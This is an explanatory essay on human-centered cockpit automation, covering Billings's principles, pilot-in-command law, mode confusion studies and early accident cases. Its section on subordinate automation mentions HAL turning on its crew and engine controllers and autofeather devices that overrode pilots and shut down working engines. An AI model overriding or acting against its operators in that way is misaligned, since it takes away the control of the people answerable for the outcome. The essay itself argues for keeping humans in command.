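# Human-Centered Automation in Aviation and the Design of Computers That Keep People Responsible

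## Who answers for a flight when computers do much of the flying?

Human-centered automation works cooperatively with human operators, who remain responsible for managing and directing it. Charles Billings, a physician and researcher at NASA, defined it in roughly those terms in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (1991), a report on airliners. The law holds one person, the pilot in command, responsible for a flight, but by 1991 computers could do nearly all of the steering. Billings argued that whoever is responsible for the flight must also be in command of the machines that fly it. In the same years, people working on the ethics of computing similarly argued that designers should build computer systems so that users remain responsible for what they do with them, and know that they are. Both arguments rest on the suspicion that a person can remain formally responsible for an outcome after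 losing the power to affect it.

### What the cockpit computers do

The autopilot is the oldest of the devices. Gyroscopes sense when the aircraft tips or turns, and the autopilot moves the control surfaces on the wings and tail to bring it back. The autopilot on Wiley Post's 1933 flight around the world steadied the aircraft in pitch (nose up or down), roll (one wing up or down) and yaw (nose left or right). In later versions, pilots could also set a compass heading and an altitude to hold. Once precise radio beacons arrived in the late 1940s and 1950s, an autopilot could follow a beam down towards a runway.

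An autothrottle adjusts engine thrust to hold a speed the pilot chooses. Early versions handled the engines roughly and disturbed the passengers, so pilots disliked them and mostly left them off. By 1991 nearly every new jet had a much smoother version, which could set the power even for the takeoff run.

Pilots give these devices their immediate orders through the mode control panel, a strip of knobs and buttons that usually sits at the top of the instrument panel, between the two pilots. The flight management system handles longer-term instructions. The crew types the route on a small keyboard unit, and the computer combines it with a database of navigation points and calculations of fuel and performance, then sends targets to the autopilot and autothrottle. Rudisill's *Crew/Automation Interaction in Space Transportation Systems*, a NASA review of what spacecraft designers could learn from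 airliners, treats joining these formerly separate systems as a major step because it made automatic control of an entire flight possible. Screens replaced many of the dials at about the same time, hence the name "glass cockpit".

How much a pilot does to turn an aircraft west depends on the automation in use. A pilot flying by hand rolls the aircraft into a bank, holds it there and levels out on the new heading. With the mode control panel, the pilot dials in 270 degrees and watches the autopilot make the turn. If the turn is already part of the route in the flight management system, the pilot only checks that it happens.

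Fly-by-wire puts a computer between the pilot and the aircraft even during "manual" flight. In older airliners, a mechanical or hydraulic system links the pilot's controls to the control surfaces. In a fly-by-wire aircraft such as the Airbus A320, the controls send electrical signals to computers, which direct the machinery that moves the surfaces. Engineers can then write limits into the software. Flight-control software with envelope protection resists or prevents inputs that would take the aircraft outside these limits, for instance by flying too slowly to stay in the air. Billings thought "envelope limitation" was the better name when the software makes a limit impossible to cross.

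Most of this equipment has modes, which are settings that determine how the automation behaves and how it interprets input. The same number on the panel may mean an angle of descent in one mode and a rate of descent in another. More modes let a pilot control the aircraft more precisely, but they also give the pilot more to keep track of.

Engineers use the term supervisory control for work in which a person instructs and monitors a machine that does the direct controlling. Billings drew a scale from direct manual control to fully autonomous operation and placed no modern airliner at either end, since even a hand-flown jet has a yaw damper, a device that automatically makes constant small corrections. According to a briefing note from the Flight Safety Foundation, a supervising pilot should know at any moment what he or she told the aircraft to do, whether it is doing it, and what the plan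 was for the next step.

Supervising automation is not always less work than flying by hand. Billings cited observations that automation reduced pilots' workload in cruise, when they had little to do anyway, and could increase it during climb and descent around airports, when they were already busy. He was unsure whether the problem was automation itself or the clumsy keyboards and displays pilots had to use to work with it.

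### What the law and morality ask of the pilot

In 1981 a US presidential task force, which was considering whether airliners could fly safely with two pilots and no flight engineer, compared the new DC-9-80 with an earlier model. It found that the number of the pilot's tasks had changed but their nature had not, and concluded that "the role of the pilot is unchanged". Billings disagreed, arguing that a pilot who no longer handles the controls for most of a flight, and who must understand and watch the equipment that does, has a different job. The disagreement is partly about whether "role" means the pilot's work or the pilot's legal position, which had not changed.

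US regulations define the pilot in command as the person who has final authority and responsibility for the operation and safety of the flight, and an airline must designate one of its pilots for the role. Under the main rule, 14 CFR 91.3 (eCFR, *§ 91.3 Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*), that person is "directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to", how the aircraft is operated. The rule does not mention whether a person or a computer is handling the controls. In an emergency that needs immediate action, the pilot may depart from the flight rules as far as the emergency requires, but must explain the departure in writing if the regulator asks.

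In practice the rule has exceptions. When the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, believes that a pilot has broken a regulation, it can seek to suspend or revoke the pilot's certificate, and the National Transportation Safety Board reviews the case. Speciale and Venhuizen (2007) reviewed the Board's decisions in *The Pilot in Command and the FARS* and found three recognized exceptions: a genuine emergency, an error by an air traffic controller, and reasonable reliance on another member of the crew. Since 1992 the Board has accepted reliance only when the task belonged to the other person, the captain had no independent duty or ability to check it, and the captain had no reason to doubt the other person's work. An autopilot is not a crew member, so a captain who wrongly trusted one would probably need a different defense.

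All this concerns legal responsibility. Moral responsibility is a matter of deserving praise or blame, and philosophers still argue about what it takes. Most accounts nevertheless share a few conditions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), and two of them run through the whole debate about automation. One is control: the person must have had some influence over the outcome, so that acting differently could have changed it. The other is knowledge. People usually escape blame if they could not reasonably have known that their actions would lead to harm. (The encyclopedia also lists freedom to choose, which opens larger questions about free will that can stay out of the cockpit.)

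Both conditions already appear in the law. In one case that Speciale and Venhuizen describe, an experienced pilot was trying out an unfamiliar aircraft type with an instructor on board. The pilot opened the throttle for takeoff, then cut the power without warning and braked hard with only 300 feet of runway left. The aircraft went through a fence and stopped in a cornfield. The Board agreed that the instructor was acting as an instructor, but refused to hold instructors strictly liable for whatever happens. The Board judges cases involving mechanical defects by whether the pilot knew, or reasonably should have known, that the aircraft was unfit to fly. A pilot who flew with a broken carburetor-heat cable lost on that ground because any pilot should know what the cable is for.

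Computers can weaken both conditions, control and knowledge. Fixed limits in fly-by-wire software deliberately take a little control from the pilot and leave it with the engineers who set the limits, perhaps years before. Knowledge is more fragile. A pilot learns what the automation is doing from the displays, and interprets them using what training has taught about the system. If the displays leave something out, or the pilot's understanding of the system is wrong, a careful pilot can give a sensible instruction and get a result that he or she had no way of expecting, while still fully meeting the legal definition of the pilot in command.

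### How doubt grew

During the 1970s the industry generally assumed that more automation was better. Cheap microprocessors then removed much of the technical limit on how far it could go. In *Flight-Deck Automation*, Wiener and Curry (1980) concluded that the question had become whether engineers should automate a function, rather than whether they could. Earl Wiener was an engineering and management professor at the University of Miami, and Renwick Curry worked at NASA's Ames Research Center in California.

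They understood why automation was attractive. Investigators attributed more than half of all aircraft accidents to human error, and fuel was becoming so expensive that a 3 percent saving could raise profits by 23 percent at one large US carrier. But they disputed the assumption that taking a task away from a person also takes away the error. When a machine does the controlling, the person becomes a monitor, and people are apt to miss rare but important signals. They also make new mistakes in setting the machine up. For example, one crew in the southern hemisphere entered its starting latitude as north. Neither the crew nor the navigation computer detected the error until after takeoff, and the aircraft had to go back because nobody could reset the system in flight.

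A training manager described above-average copilots who had spent as little as eight or nine months on the highly automated Lockheed L-1011. By the time they moved to the older Boeing 707 to train as captains, they had grown passive, and the airline doubled their training time on actual routes.

This evidence was only suggestive. Wiener and Curry worked from accident reports, brief incident summaries, interviews and letters like that one, none of which can show how common a problem is. They said that no specific accident or incident had yet been traced to lost flying skill, and they gave full credit to the ground proximity warning system, which sounds an alarm when an aircraft is about to fly into terrain and had sharply reduced such crashes. Their remark that cockpit automation might already have passed its best point was only a suspicion. On who answers for a flight, they predicted that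 decisions such as where to divert in trouble would always stay with the pilot. Their reasons included legal liability, the complexity of the decisions and the cost of the software.

Billings acknowledged that US accident rates had stayed level or fallen over the decade that highly automated, two-pilot airliners had been flying. He was still concerned because the totals concealed a new class of preventable accident, which arose from the way crews and their equipment interacted. In some cases the automation had worked exactly as designed, but in a mode that was unsafe in the circumstances. In others a warning device had failed after crews had come to rely on it. Designers had meant such devices as a backup in case a pilot forgot a check, but after years of dependable service, crews were relying on some of them as their main safeguard. Growth made the problem more pressing, since forecasters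 expected passenger numbers to rise by 75 percent by the end of the century. If flights grew at a similar rate, a constant accident rate would mean many more crashes.

The airlines had reached a similar view. In 1989 the Air Transport Association, the trade body of the US carriers, published a national plan for improving safety through human factors, the study of how people work with equipment. Aircraft automation was first on the plan's list. The association questioned whether the maximum available automation was always appropriate. Its fundamental complaint was "the lack of a scientifically based philosophy of automation", meaning a principled account of which tasks should go to the machine and which to the pilot. Billings wrote his 1991 report largely in response.

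Billings was born in Boston in 1929, went to music school before university, and entered medical school with a background entirely in the arts, according to an obituary from the Aerospace Medical Association (2010). He was already a pilot when he was drafted, and he served with a fighter wing in England as a US Air Force flight surgeon, a doctor who looks after aircrew. He later ran the aviation medicine program at Ohio State University, where he taught for 15 years before joining NASA, according to Wesleyan University's *CHARLES E. BILLINGS ’50* (2013). The Aerospace Medical Association dates his move to NASA Ames to 1983, but that must be too late, because he was already signing reports from Ames in 1976. He retired as the center's chief scientist and returned to Ohio State, where he worked until his death in 2010.

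The 1976 report concerned the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which Billings helped to create. The FAA can take away the certificate of a pilot who reports a mistake, so it asked NASA, which has no power to punish anyone, to collect the reports and remove the names, as *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* recounts. The system opened on April 15, 1976, and received 1,464 reports in its first quarter. Its staff were already planning to study the human problems of automation, in the air and on the ground. By 2021 the total had passed 1.8 million, according to *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, a presentation by the system's director, Hooey (2021). Voluntary reports cannot establish how often something happens, because nobody knows how much goes unreported, but they do reveal confusions that crews recovered from, which accident statistics would not include.

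In *Human-centred automation for ATM*, the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, who assisted Billings on a later book, recalled their conversations about air traffic controllers. He remembered Billings as blunt in holding that nobody can fairly be made to answer for something over which they lack full authority. US law already granted pilots that authority in words. In 1991, Billings took that grant as his axiom and set out to determine what cockpit automation would have to be like for pilots to be able to exercise their authority.

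## What did Billings require of cockpit automation?

Billings argued that the pilot must be in command because the pilot answers for the safety of the flight. To command the flight, the pilot must be involved in it, and staying involved requires knowing how it is going. Because automation can fail, the pilot must be able to monitor it, which is possible only if its normal behavior is predictable. Pilots also make mistakes, so the automation should monitor the pilot. Monitoring in either direction works only if the pilot and the automation each have information about the other's intent.

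Billings called command an axiom and the requirements after it corollaries, as if the doctrine were a mathematical proof. But elsewhere he described automation as partly an art, expected readers to dispute much of what he wrote, and hoped the disputes would lead to safer designs. His evidence came from accident and incident reports, other researchers' field studies, and 35 years of working with pilots, airlines and manufacturers. This evidence is relevant to some steps in his argument, but others hardly need it because they follow from what the words mean, and one is a moral judgement.

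### Why have a pilot at all?

Billings counted automation as a tool, even if it could learn and act independently to some degree. He borrowed from the engineer William Rouse the idea that the airplane exists to help the pilot, who is responsible for getting the passengers to their destination, rather than the pilot existing to serve the airplane. A fully robotic aircraft falls outside human-centered automation by definition, because nobody has a critical role in it once the designers have finished. Billings therefore could not use the doctrine to show that airliners need pilots, and had to argue for that separately.

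Billings conceded that machines could already carry out the mechanical work of a flight under ideal conditions, but weather changes and aircraft break in ways that nobody predicted. His examples from the late 1980s were a catastrophic engine failure on a DC-10 at Sioux City, a cargo door failure on a 747 and a fuselage failure on a 737 over Hawaii. In an older case, the crew of an L-1011 landed safely at Los Angeles with a control-surface fault that no written procedure covered.

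Billings relied on people to handle such surprises because they can pick out signals from noise, reason well under uncertainty, and form abstract concepts. They also learn from experience, so they can respond to new situations. Artificial intelligence had not yet fulfilled its promise, and he wrote that computers could do that only in narrow, well-understood domains and might never match the flexibility that people brought to aviation.

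Much of this is out of date. General-purpose AI systems now reason under uncertainty across a very wide range of subjects and solve problems that nobody prepared them for. The claim about narrow domains is false, and the suggestion that computers might never be so flexible now has little support. The aviation examples are harder to dismiss, because a crew with a torn fuselage has to cope in real time and at the first attempt, and a machine's general reasoning ability does not show that it would do so reliably.

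Billings's praise of people as detectors is also in some tension with Wiener and Curry's warning about pilots as monitors. A pilot may be very good at recognizing an odd vibration but poor at staying alert for one through a long night flight.

Billings warned that computers fail in unpredictable ways at unpredictable times. This warning applies even more to systems that learn, because no engineer wrote down the rules they follow. He thought computers lacked the ability to adapt, but he also thought that decision-making systems in the cockpit should probably not adapt at all, since pilots would find them hard to predict.

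### From responsibility to command

Billings argued that if pilots are to remain responsible, they must keep the authority to command. This is a judgement about fairness that no accident statistic could prove, and the same one Dekker remembered from his conversations with Billings about controllers. Someone could accept Billings's condition and conclude instead that pilots should stop being responsible once the computer decides. Billings did not pursue this because under the law the pilot was already responsible, and he assumed that would continue.

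Billings objected to a halfway arrangement in which people answer for judgements a computer has made, and he feared that it was coming in air traffic control. The MITRE Corporation, an engineering firm that advised the FAA, had described a future automated system in which controllers would stay responsible for keeping aircraft apart. Billings agreed that they should, but he was uneasy about any system that required them to assume the computer had given each aircraft a conflict-free path.

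Billings also had a practical reason for keeping pilots in command. Automation breaks down, and somebody must notice, correct the effects and keep flying until it works again. Unlike the argument from fairness, this one can be tested against evidence, and it would weaken if the automation failed less often than the pilots who stood in for it.

Because automation can fail, Billings held that designers must never use it to put an aircraft, or the traffic around it, into a state that people could not manage if the automation stopped working. The industry already made an exception by letting automatic systems land aircraft when cloud is below 200 feet and visibility is under half a mile, since pilots may not see well enough to land safely. Planners now wanted to add other maneuvers that required great precision, such as approaches to closely spaced parallel runways. Billings would accept these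 only if pilots had enough information to follow what was happening throughout and a safe way out if something failed, so that they could stay in command by judging when to abandon the maneuver.

### Staying involved

The argument that pilots must be involved to be in command depends most heavily on facts about people. By definition, a captain could delegate everything, read a newspaper and still be in command. Billings claimed that such a captain would be unable to take over properly when something went wrong. He pointed to a China Airlines 747 near San Francisco. After an engine failed, the autopilot kept compensating until it was working at its limits, and the crew missed several indications in plain view. He thought the crew had been too remote from the details of what the machine was doing.

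The case is consistent with the claim but does not prove it. Billings acknowledged that crews of older aircraft had also overlooked things that were clearly visible in the cockpit, and there is no way to test whether a busier captain would have done better on the same flight.

Billings held that pilots could stay involved by managing people and machines as well as by handling the controls, but the work had to be real. He expected them to resent and work around any task that designers added only to check that someone was still there. One airline had suggested giving long-haul crews the means to keep replanning the flight for economy. He also cited Soviet scientists and physicians who had worked with cosmonauts on long missions. The cosmonauts became much worse at repetitive tasks, but new and intellectually demanding tasks could still engage them after many months.

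### Information and monitoring

Pilots clearly need information to stay involved. Billings wrote that without it, their decisions approach randomness. How much information to give them is a question for research. In experiments, pilots had asked for everything that might be relevant, even if it meant more work, but people cannot absorb very much at once, and nobody can predict what they will miss. Billings concluded that less is generally better, provided it is the right information for the moment.

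Billings was wary of the "dark cockpit", in which indicator lights come on only when something needs attention. This reduces clutter, but an unlit panel can mean either that all is well or that the indicator has failed.

Monitoring depends largely on predictability, because a pilot who doesn't know what the autopilot should do next cannot tell when it is doing the wrong thing. An erratic system could in principle warn pilots of its own faults, and Billings wanted such warnings too, but warning devices also fail. He even said that pilots must treat any behavior they could not have predicted as a malfunction.

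The requirement that automation monitor pilots rests on the record of human error, not on the principle that pilots are in command. In two cases, pilots of twin-engine jets shut off the fuel to both engines shortly after takeoff, thinking they were operating the electronic engine controllers. A computer could have prompted the pilots to confirm the action. Billings recognized that blocking it would have limited the pilots' authority, and that a computer cannot distinguish a pilot who has decided to do nothing from one who has forgotten to act.

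Knowing the plan removes some of this ambiguity, because without it a monitor cannot tell a mistake from a deliberate change. In normal flying, pilots state their intentions in a flight plan and controllers reply with a clearance. Emergencies disrupt this exchange. In one study of incident reports, handling an in-flight emergency led to another problem in about a third of cases, most often for other aircraft. Billings thought better communication of intent would probably have prevented some of these problems, though he admitted he could not show this from the reports.

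### Who acts by default?

One way to keep pilots involved is management by consent, in which the automation acts only after the pilot agrees. Under management by exception, it acts unless the pilot stops it. Most flight management systems of the time worked by exception, flying the programmed route unless the crew changed it. The Airbus A320, however, would not start its programmed descent from cruise until a pilot enabled it. Billings knew of no earlier aircraft that used management by consent.

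Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, had put similar arrangements on a ten-level scale of automation, which the National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997) reproduces in its discussion of air traffic control. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level six, the person has a limited time to veto the suggestion before the computer carries it out. At level seven, the computer acts and then informs the person. Levels five and six can look almost the same to an attentive pilot, but if the pilot is asleep, the computer changes what the aircraft is doing only at level six. Neither level is always safer, since an aircraft waiting for approval at level five could start its descent late and arrive too high.

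Billings preferred consent, at least as something to explore, because it would tell pilots what the automation was about to do and give them a chance to object. He also saw that a pilot who agrees to the same prompt on every flight will soon agree without thinking. He insisted on "informed consent" but admitted that researchers did not yet know how to keep consent from becoming perfunctory. He suggested that even a yaw damper in an older jet could count as working by consent, because the pilots could switch it off. That stretches the word too far, since a device that runs until somebody stops it is working by exception.

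Getting consent also takes time. The National Research Council recounts that the nuclear industry adopted a rule that any safety action needed within ten minutes of a major event must be automatic, while the operators watch without intervening.

### Ten attributes in five pairs

The principles describe a relationship between pilot and machine. Billings also gave designers a list of ten attributes that the equipment itself should have. He arranged them in pairs, following Delmar Fadden of Boeing, who had pointed out that emphasizing one attribute may mean giving up some of another.

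| Attribute | Paired attribute |
|---|---|
| Accountable: the pilot can get reasons for what it does | Subordinate: it remains under the pilot's command |
| Predictable: pilots can foretell its behavior from experience | Adaptable: its behavior can change with circumstances |
| Comprehensible: pilots can understand it | Flexible: pilots can use it in ways that suit the conditions and themselves |
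| Dependable: it does what pilots order and never makes matters worse | Informative: it keeps the pilot informed |
| Error-resistant: it makes mistakes hard to commit | Error-tolerant: it catches mistakes or limits their effects |

Billings required automation to be accountable, meaning that the pilot could request and receive a justification for its decisions. Accountable people have to explain what they did, often to somebody who can penalize them, but Billings's definition included only the explanation. Nobody could sensibly blame the automation, and it took over none of the pilot's responsibility.

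The need for such explanations was fairly new. Older autopilots carried out orders the pilot had just given, so there was nothing to explain. A more advanced system might alter a climb to save fuel because someone had set that objective earlier. The decision aids then in development would recommend or take actions for reasons the crew might not see.

A crew about to hit a mountain or another aircraft has no time to evaluate an explanation. Billings offered two ways around this. The equipment can supply the reasons in advance, as the airborne collision avoidance system does when it points out nearby traffic before advising a maneuver. Otherwise, pilots must learn the device's rules so thoroughly in training that they have already accepted what it will do. Either way, the explanation has to make sense to a pilot. A list of sensor voltages might accurately explain why an engine shut down but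 wouldn't help the crew.

Billings did not fully explain why accountability should be in tension with subordination. His point is probably that automation's actions need to be justified only when it acts independently, and the more independently it acts, the harder it is for the pilot to stay in control of everything it does. He warned that subordination must never become "insubordination", and mentioned HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that turns on its crew. He wrote that such a scenario was almost technically possible, but was philosophically unacceptable as long as human operators remained responsible for the outcome.

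As a forecast, this is hard to reconcile with his belief that computers might never have human flexibility. It makes more sense if he was thinking only of machines that could override their operators, and he had simpler examples of those. Some electronic engine controllers cut an engine to idle if it ran too fast, whether or not the other engines were working, and the crew could not disable the feature. Much older devices automatically feathered the propeller of a failed engine, turning its blades edge-on to the airflow to reduce drag. These devices gave the pilot no notice before they acted, and several accidents followed when they shut down engines that were working normally. Neither kind of device had anything like HAL's intelligence, and they were insubordinate only in the sense that the pilot could not stop them in time.

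A 1976 incident shows a drawback of adaptability. A wide-body jet was landing in a mode that let the pilot steer through the autopilot by moving the normal controls. Near the ground, the jet seemed to hang in the air with its nose 14 degrees up, and its tail struck the runway. Nobody in the crew had noticed that the autopilot was still engaged and that the controls were therefore not working as they would in ordinary manual flight. Some airlines later disabled the mode on new aircraft.

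Billings did not distinguish strictly between "adaptable" and "flexible", and used both to mean giving pilots a range of options. Each option is one more thing to learn, and military studies had found that pilots of advanced strike aircraft rarely used more than a few of the available attack modes, though they became extremely proficient with those. He still wanted airline pilots to have choices, because they differ in experience and get tired. He proposed that each pilot's preferences could be loaded into the aircraft from a disk or cassette.

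Dependability and information conflict for a different reason. A perfectly dependable system might not need to tell the pilot anything. No system is perfectly dependable, so pilots need information, but each added item is one more thing that they may miss or that may be wrong. For example, engineers can make a warning device more sensitive so that it misses fewer real hazards, but it will then give more false alarms.

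In an example from the National Research Council, a device detects 99.9 percent of hazardous situations and sounds falsely in 5.94 percent of safe ones, and one situation in a thousand is hazardous. In 100,000 situations, the device will detect practically all of the 100 hazards but also give about 5,900 false alarms. Only about one alarm in 60 is real, so a crew may learn from experience to respond slowly.

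Billings said that error resistance and error tolerance do not conflict. Clear displays and simple procedures provide resistance by making mistakes less likely, and checks provide tolerance by catching some of the mistakes that still occur. For example, a navigation computer could ask a pilot to confirm a western longitude entered between two eastern ones. Tolerance also protects the pilot's command, because equipment that asks for confirmation instead of refusing leaves pilots free to depart from normal practice when an emergency requires it.

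### The MD-11

The McDonnell Douglas MD-11 was a long-range successor to the DC-10 with a radically redesigned cockpit for two pilots. Its designers worried about workload, so they automated much of the management of the fuel, hydraulic, electrical and other systems. When designers knew what they wanted the pilot to do, their strategy, in the words of their chief of MD-11 operations, was "don't tell him, do it".

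Billings described what happened when one of the hydraulic systems lost its fluid. A computer called an aircraft system controller detected the low quantity and switched off the two pumps in that system. A message appeared on the alert display, and a button on the systems panel lit up. When a pilot pressed the button, a diagram showed the empty reservoir and the inactive pumps, and a list showed the consequences for the rest of the flight, such as a limit on the flaps. The pilot did not have to look at the diagram immediately, because the computer had already taken the necessary action.

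Pilots kept a good deal of command. They could operate any of these systems manually, and Douglas had not fully automated any action that would irreversibly affect the aircraft's ability to complete its flight. Pilots could also reverse a controller's action by returning to manual operation, although this was not encouraged and meant giving up the controllers' protection.

The design also did well on information and accountability. The diagram showed the pilot what had failed, what the computer had done about it and what would follow. The message appeared automatically, and a fuller account was available if the pilot wanted it.

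Monitoring was harder because a broken sensor could produce the same display as a real loss of fluid. The computer might then switch off healthy pumps, and the diagram would make that decision look correct. The pilot would have to discover the error from other evidence.

The design was weakest at keeping pilots involved. Billings classed it as autonomous operation, which goes further than management by exception because the pilot has no chance to object beforehand. It would be at about level seven on Sheridan's scale. Requiring consent would have involved the pilots again, but it would also have given them more to do during a failure, which Douglas had built the controllers to avoid.

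The design seemed to Billings to have reduced workload, but he wanted to see more experience with it before deciding whether such systems should act without consent. He said the designer had a heavy responsibility to ensure that the automatic action was always appropriate and could never make the situation worse. He thought this might be fairly easy to establish for many simple faults.

The MD-11 shows that Billings's requirements can conflict. He gave only rough guidance on which should take priority, saying that compromises should err towards keeping the pilot in the loop. The National Research Council later listed 18 meanings people had given to human-centered automation, including most of his principles, and warned that these innocuous-looking aims often conflict.

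### Complexity, coupling, autonomy and opacity

Billings (1996) put more weight on diagnosing problems with automation in *Human-Centered Aviation Automation*, published five years after the first memorandum. By then there was more experience with highly automated aircraft, including many incidents and a few serious accidents. He related the problems to the automation's complexity, coupling, autonomy and opacity.

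Complexity is how much there is to understand, such as the number of modes and the rules for each. Coupling means that the parts depend on one another, so a change in one alters how another behaves. Autonomy is the ability to act without a new instruction from the pilot. Opacity means that feedback is inadequate, so the pilot cannot see, or cannot easily see, what the automation is doing.

All four had appeared in some form in 1991, and they correspond fairly well to the earlier principles. Opacity leaves the pilot uninformed, complexity and coupling make the automation hard to predict, and autonomy reduces the pilot's involvement. The later list has the advantage of helping to explain why the problems occur together. The MD-11's controllers were highly autonomous, but they reported what they had done. Otherwise, pilots would have had little reason to suspect a change until they tried to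 use the affected system.

The remedy also changed somewhat in emphasis. Billings's 1991 definition already included cooperation, but he based his argument on command. In the 1996 memorandum, he called for better communication, coordination and cooperation between the human and machine parts of the system. A year later, he expanded the two technical reports into *Aviation Automation*, a book about aircraft and air traffic control, and argued that success or failure depended on how people and machines interacted. He added that the four problems also existed in other fields where conditions change quickly.

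The four properties need different fixes. Better displays can greatly reduce opacity but help less with coupling, because a pilot who can read every setting on the panel may still not know how changing one will affect the others.

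## How did trained crews lose track of what the automation was doing?

Typing a password with Caps Lock on is a simple mode error. The typist presses the right keys, but the keyboard is in a mode where they produce the wrong characters. Any device with modes allows this mistake, because an action that is correct in one mode may be wrong in another. The psychologist Donald Norman observed that people make more errors when the rules change from one mode to the next.

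Psychologists first studied mode errors in word processors and similar machines, which do nothing until the user acts. In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (1993), Nadine Sarter and David Woods of Ohio State University argued that this account no longer fit airliners, because cockpit automation can change modes without an immediate command from the pilot. Woods had helped review drafts of Billings's 1991 report.

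The automation sometimes changes mode because the aircraft has reached a target or a limit. An aircraft climbing to 10,000 feet, for example, switches modes to level off there. If the pilot of a Boeing 737-300 selects a climb so steep that the aircraft slows too much, the automation abandons the selected rate and switches to a mode that protects the speed. The rate of climb may then change dramatically without any pilot input. The effect of a button can also depend on what another part of the system is doing, or on what the other pilot entered earlier.

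The only immediate sign of a new mode may be a few letters in the corner of a display, such as "THR HOLD". The aircraft may not do anything unusual until much later. Users of a word processor have to press something to make a mode error, but a pilot can make one by doing nothing when the automation needs correcting.

Pilots have other things to look at during a flight, so they check the mode labels when they expect a change. Their expectations depend on how they think the system works. A pilot who slightly misunderstands it will therefore tend to look at the wrong moment and miss the evidence that would have corrected the misunderstanding.

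The result is often an automation surprise, in which the automation does something its operators did not expect or fails to do something they expected. Earl Wiener used to say that the most common questions in a glass cockpit were what the automation was doing, why it was doing that, and what it would do next. Sarter and Woods added a fourth, which was how it had got into its current mode.

### What pilots did not know they did not know

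Wiener surveyed Boeing 757 pilots in the 1980s. More than half of those with over a year on the aircraft agreed that its automation still surprised them, and about a fifth said it had modes and features they did not understand. These figures did not show what the surprises were, so Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots who flew the 737-300 for one airline and asked them to describe actual incidents.

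The 135 pilots who replied had flown the type for an average of 944 hours. Forty-five percent agreed that the flight management system still had modes and features they did not understand, as did 51 percent of those with less than 1,200 hours of airline flying on the aircraft. Only 15 percent of the pilots contacted replied, and those with a story to tell may have been more likely to reply, so the descriptions of incidents are more useful than the percentages.

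In one incident, air traffic control told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000. The pilots did so but left the old cruising altitude in the computer. When they reached the point where the automatic descent should have begun, the aircraft stayed level and slowed from 280 to 190 knots while they worked out what was wrong. Once they started the descent, the automation flew the aircraft down at 6,000 feet per minute to rejoin the planned path, which set off an alert at air traffic control.

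There were 28 reports of mode changes that the pilots had not commanded. Another 54 were about the computer rejecting what pilots typed, mostly because the airline's aircraft ran three slightly different versions of the software.

Sarter and Woods also watched ten crews learning to fly the 737-300. The pilots soon mastered the basic operations, which the course taught as a set of recipes, but many still had trouble with unfamiliar situations in the last sessions. The researchers used these observations and the survey to design an experiment that would put pilots into such situations.

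Twenty airline pilots each flew a simulated trip of about an hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had flown the 737-300 in service and averaged about 1,000 hours in glass cockpits. The other six were about to finish their training on the 737-300. An instructor played the other pilot and the air traffic controllers, while an observer recorded what the pilots did and asked them questions in quiet moments.

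Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had difficulty with any of the routine tasks, such as changing the route or flying a holding pattern. They did much worse when the researchers asked how they would abandon a takeoff at 40 knots with the autothrottle on. Sixteen said they would pull the throttles back, use reverse thrust and brake. But below 64 knots the autothrottle is still setting takeoff power, and it will push the throttles forward again unless the pilot disconnects it.

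When the researchers asked about the autothrottle directly, three of the sixteen realized what they had left out. They had the knowledge but had not applied it, which psychologists call inert knowledge. Two others were unsure and said they would hold the throttles back by hand just in case. Only four pilots had included the step from the start, and one thought it was simply standard procedure.

The pilots also had to explain how they would leave the automatic approach mode after it had locked on to the radio beams leading to the runway. A controller might order this to prevent a collision. Three pilots knew all three ways to leave the mode, and seven knew none. Six wrongly thought that pressing the approach button again would work.

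Later in the flight, the researchers switched off the radio beam that guides the descent. The corresponding symbols disappeared from the display, but some pilots took several minutes to notice, even though they were looking straight at it. This supports Billings's unease about the dark cockpit, where pilots also have to interpret the absence of an indication correctly.

Experience helped with some tasks. After entering a new target, such as an altitude, five of the six trainees forgot at least once to activate a mode that would take the aircraft to it. Only two of the 14 experienced pilots did this. Sarter and Woods suggested that pilots were treating the automation like a colleague who would understand that entering a new target meant they wanted the aircraft to go there.

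Experience helped less with situations that seldom come up in service. Pilots can fly for years using a few familiar modes without discovering the gaps in what they know about the rest. "I never knew that I did not know this," one participant said afterwards. If that is common, surveys like Wiener's will underestimate the problem, because they rely on pilots to report their own ignorance.

The experiment shows that qualified, experienced pilots could have serious gaps in their understanding without knowing it. The percentages do not measure how often pilots make these errors in flight, because Sarter and Woods chose situations that they suspected would cause trouble, and their volunteers described the abandoned takeoff without performing it. A pilot who felt the throttles moving forward might well have stopped them.

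### The cases available in 1991

Billings could not use this experiment in his first report, and two of the accidents that did most to publicize mode confusion had not yet happened. The mishaps he listed in 1991 varied, and the choice of mode was decisive in only two of them.

An Aeromexico DC-10 was climbing away from Frankfurt with its autopilot holding a rate of climb instead of a speed. The autopilot kept holding that rate until the aircraft became too slow and stalled. The crew recovered the aircraft. In a later case, an Indian Airlines A320 crashed at Bangalore in 1990.

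Airliners crashed on takeoff at Detroit and Dallas after their crews had apparently failed to check that the wings were set correctly. Billings thought crews had come to rely on automatic warnings to catch such omissions, but the warnings failed in both cases. A Scandinavian Airlines DC-10 ran into trouble landing at New York because its automatic speed control was unreliable and the crew trusted it too much. The crew of a China Airlines 747 near San Francisco did not notice that the autopilot was working at its limits. These four cases of failed warnings, over-reliance or poor monitoring support Billings's broader argument about keeping pilots informed and involved, but they are not evidence of mode confusion.

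### Bangalore, 1990

The Indian Airlines A320 was approaching Bangalore in clear weather on February 14, 1990, with 146 people on board. Captain Fernandez was flying, on the first of the ten check flights he needed to qualify as an A320 captain. Captain Gopujkar was supervising from the right-hand seat. Seven miles out, with the runway in sight, they switched off the autopilot but left on the flight directors and the autothrust, Airbus's name for its autothrottle. A flight director puts bars on a pilot's display to show how to pitch and bank the aircraft in the selected mode.

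The mode determined what the engines did even when a pilot was flying by hand. In speed mode, the autothrust adjusted the power to hold the target speed of 132 knots. In idle open descent mode, it left the engines at idle, and the pilot was supposed to control the speed by following the flight director bars, lowering the nose if the aircraft became too slow. A pilot who ignored the bars and held the nose up to reach the runway would steadily lose speed.

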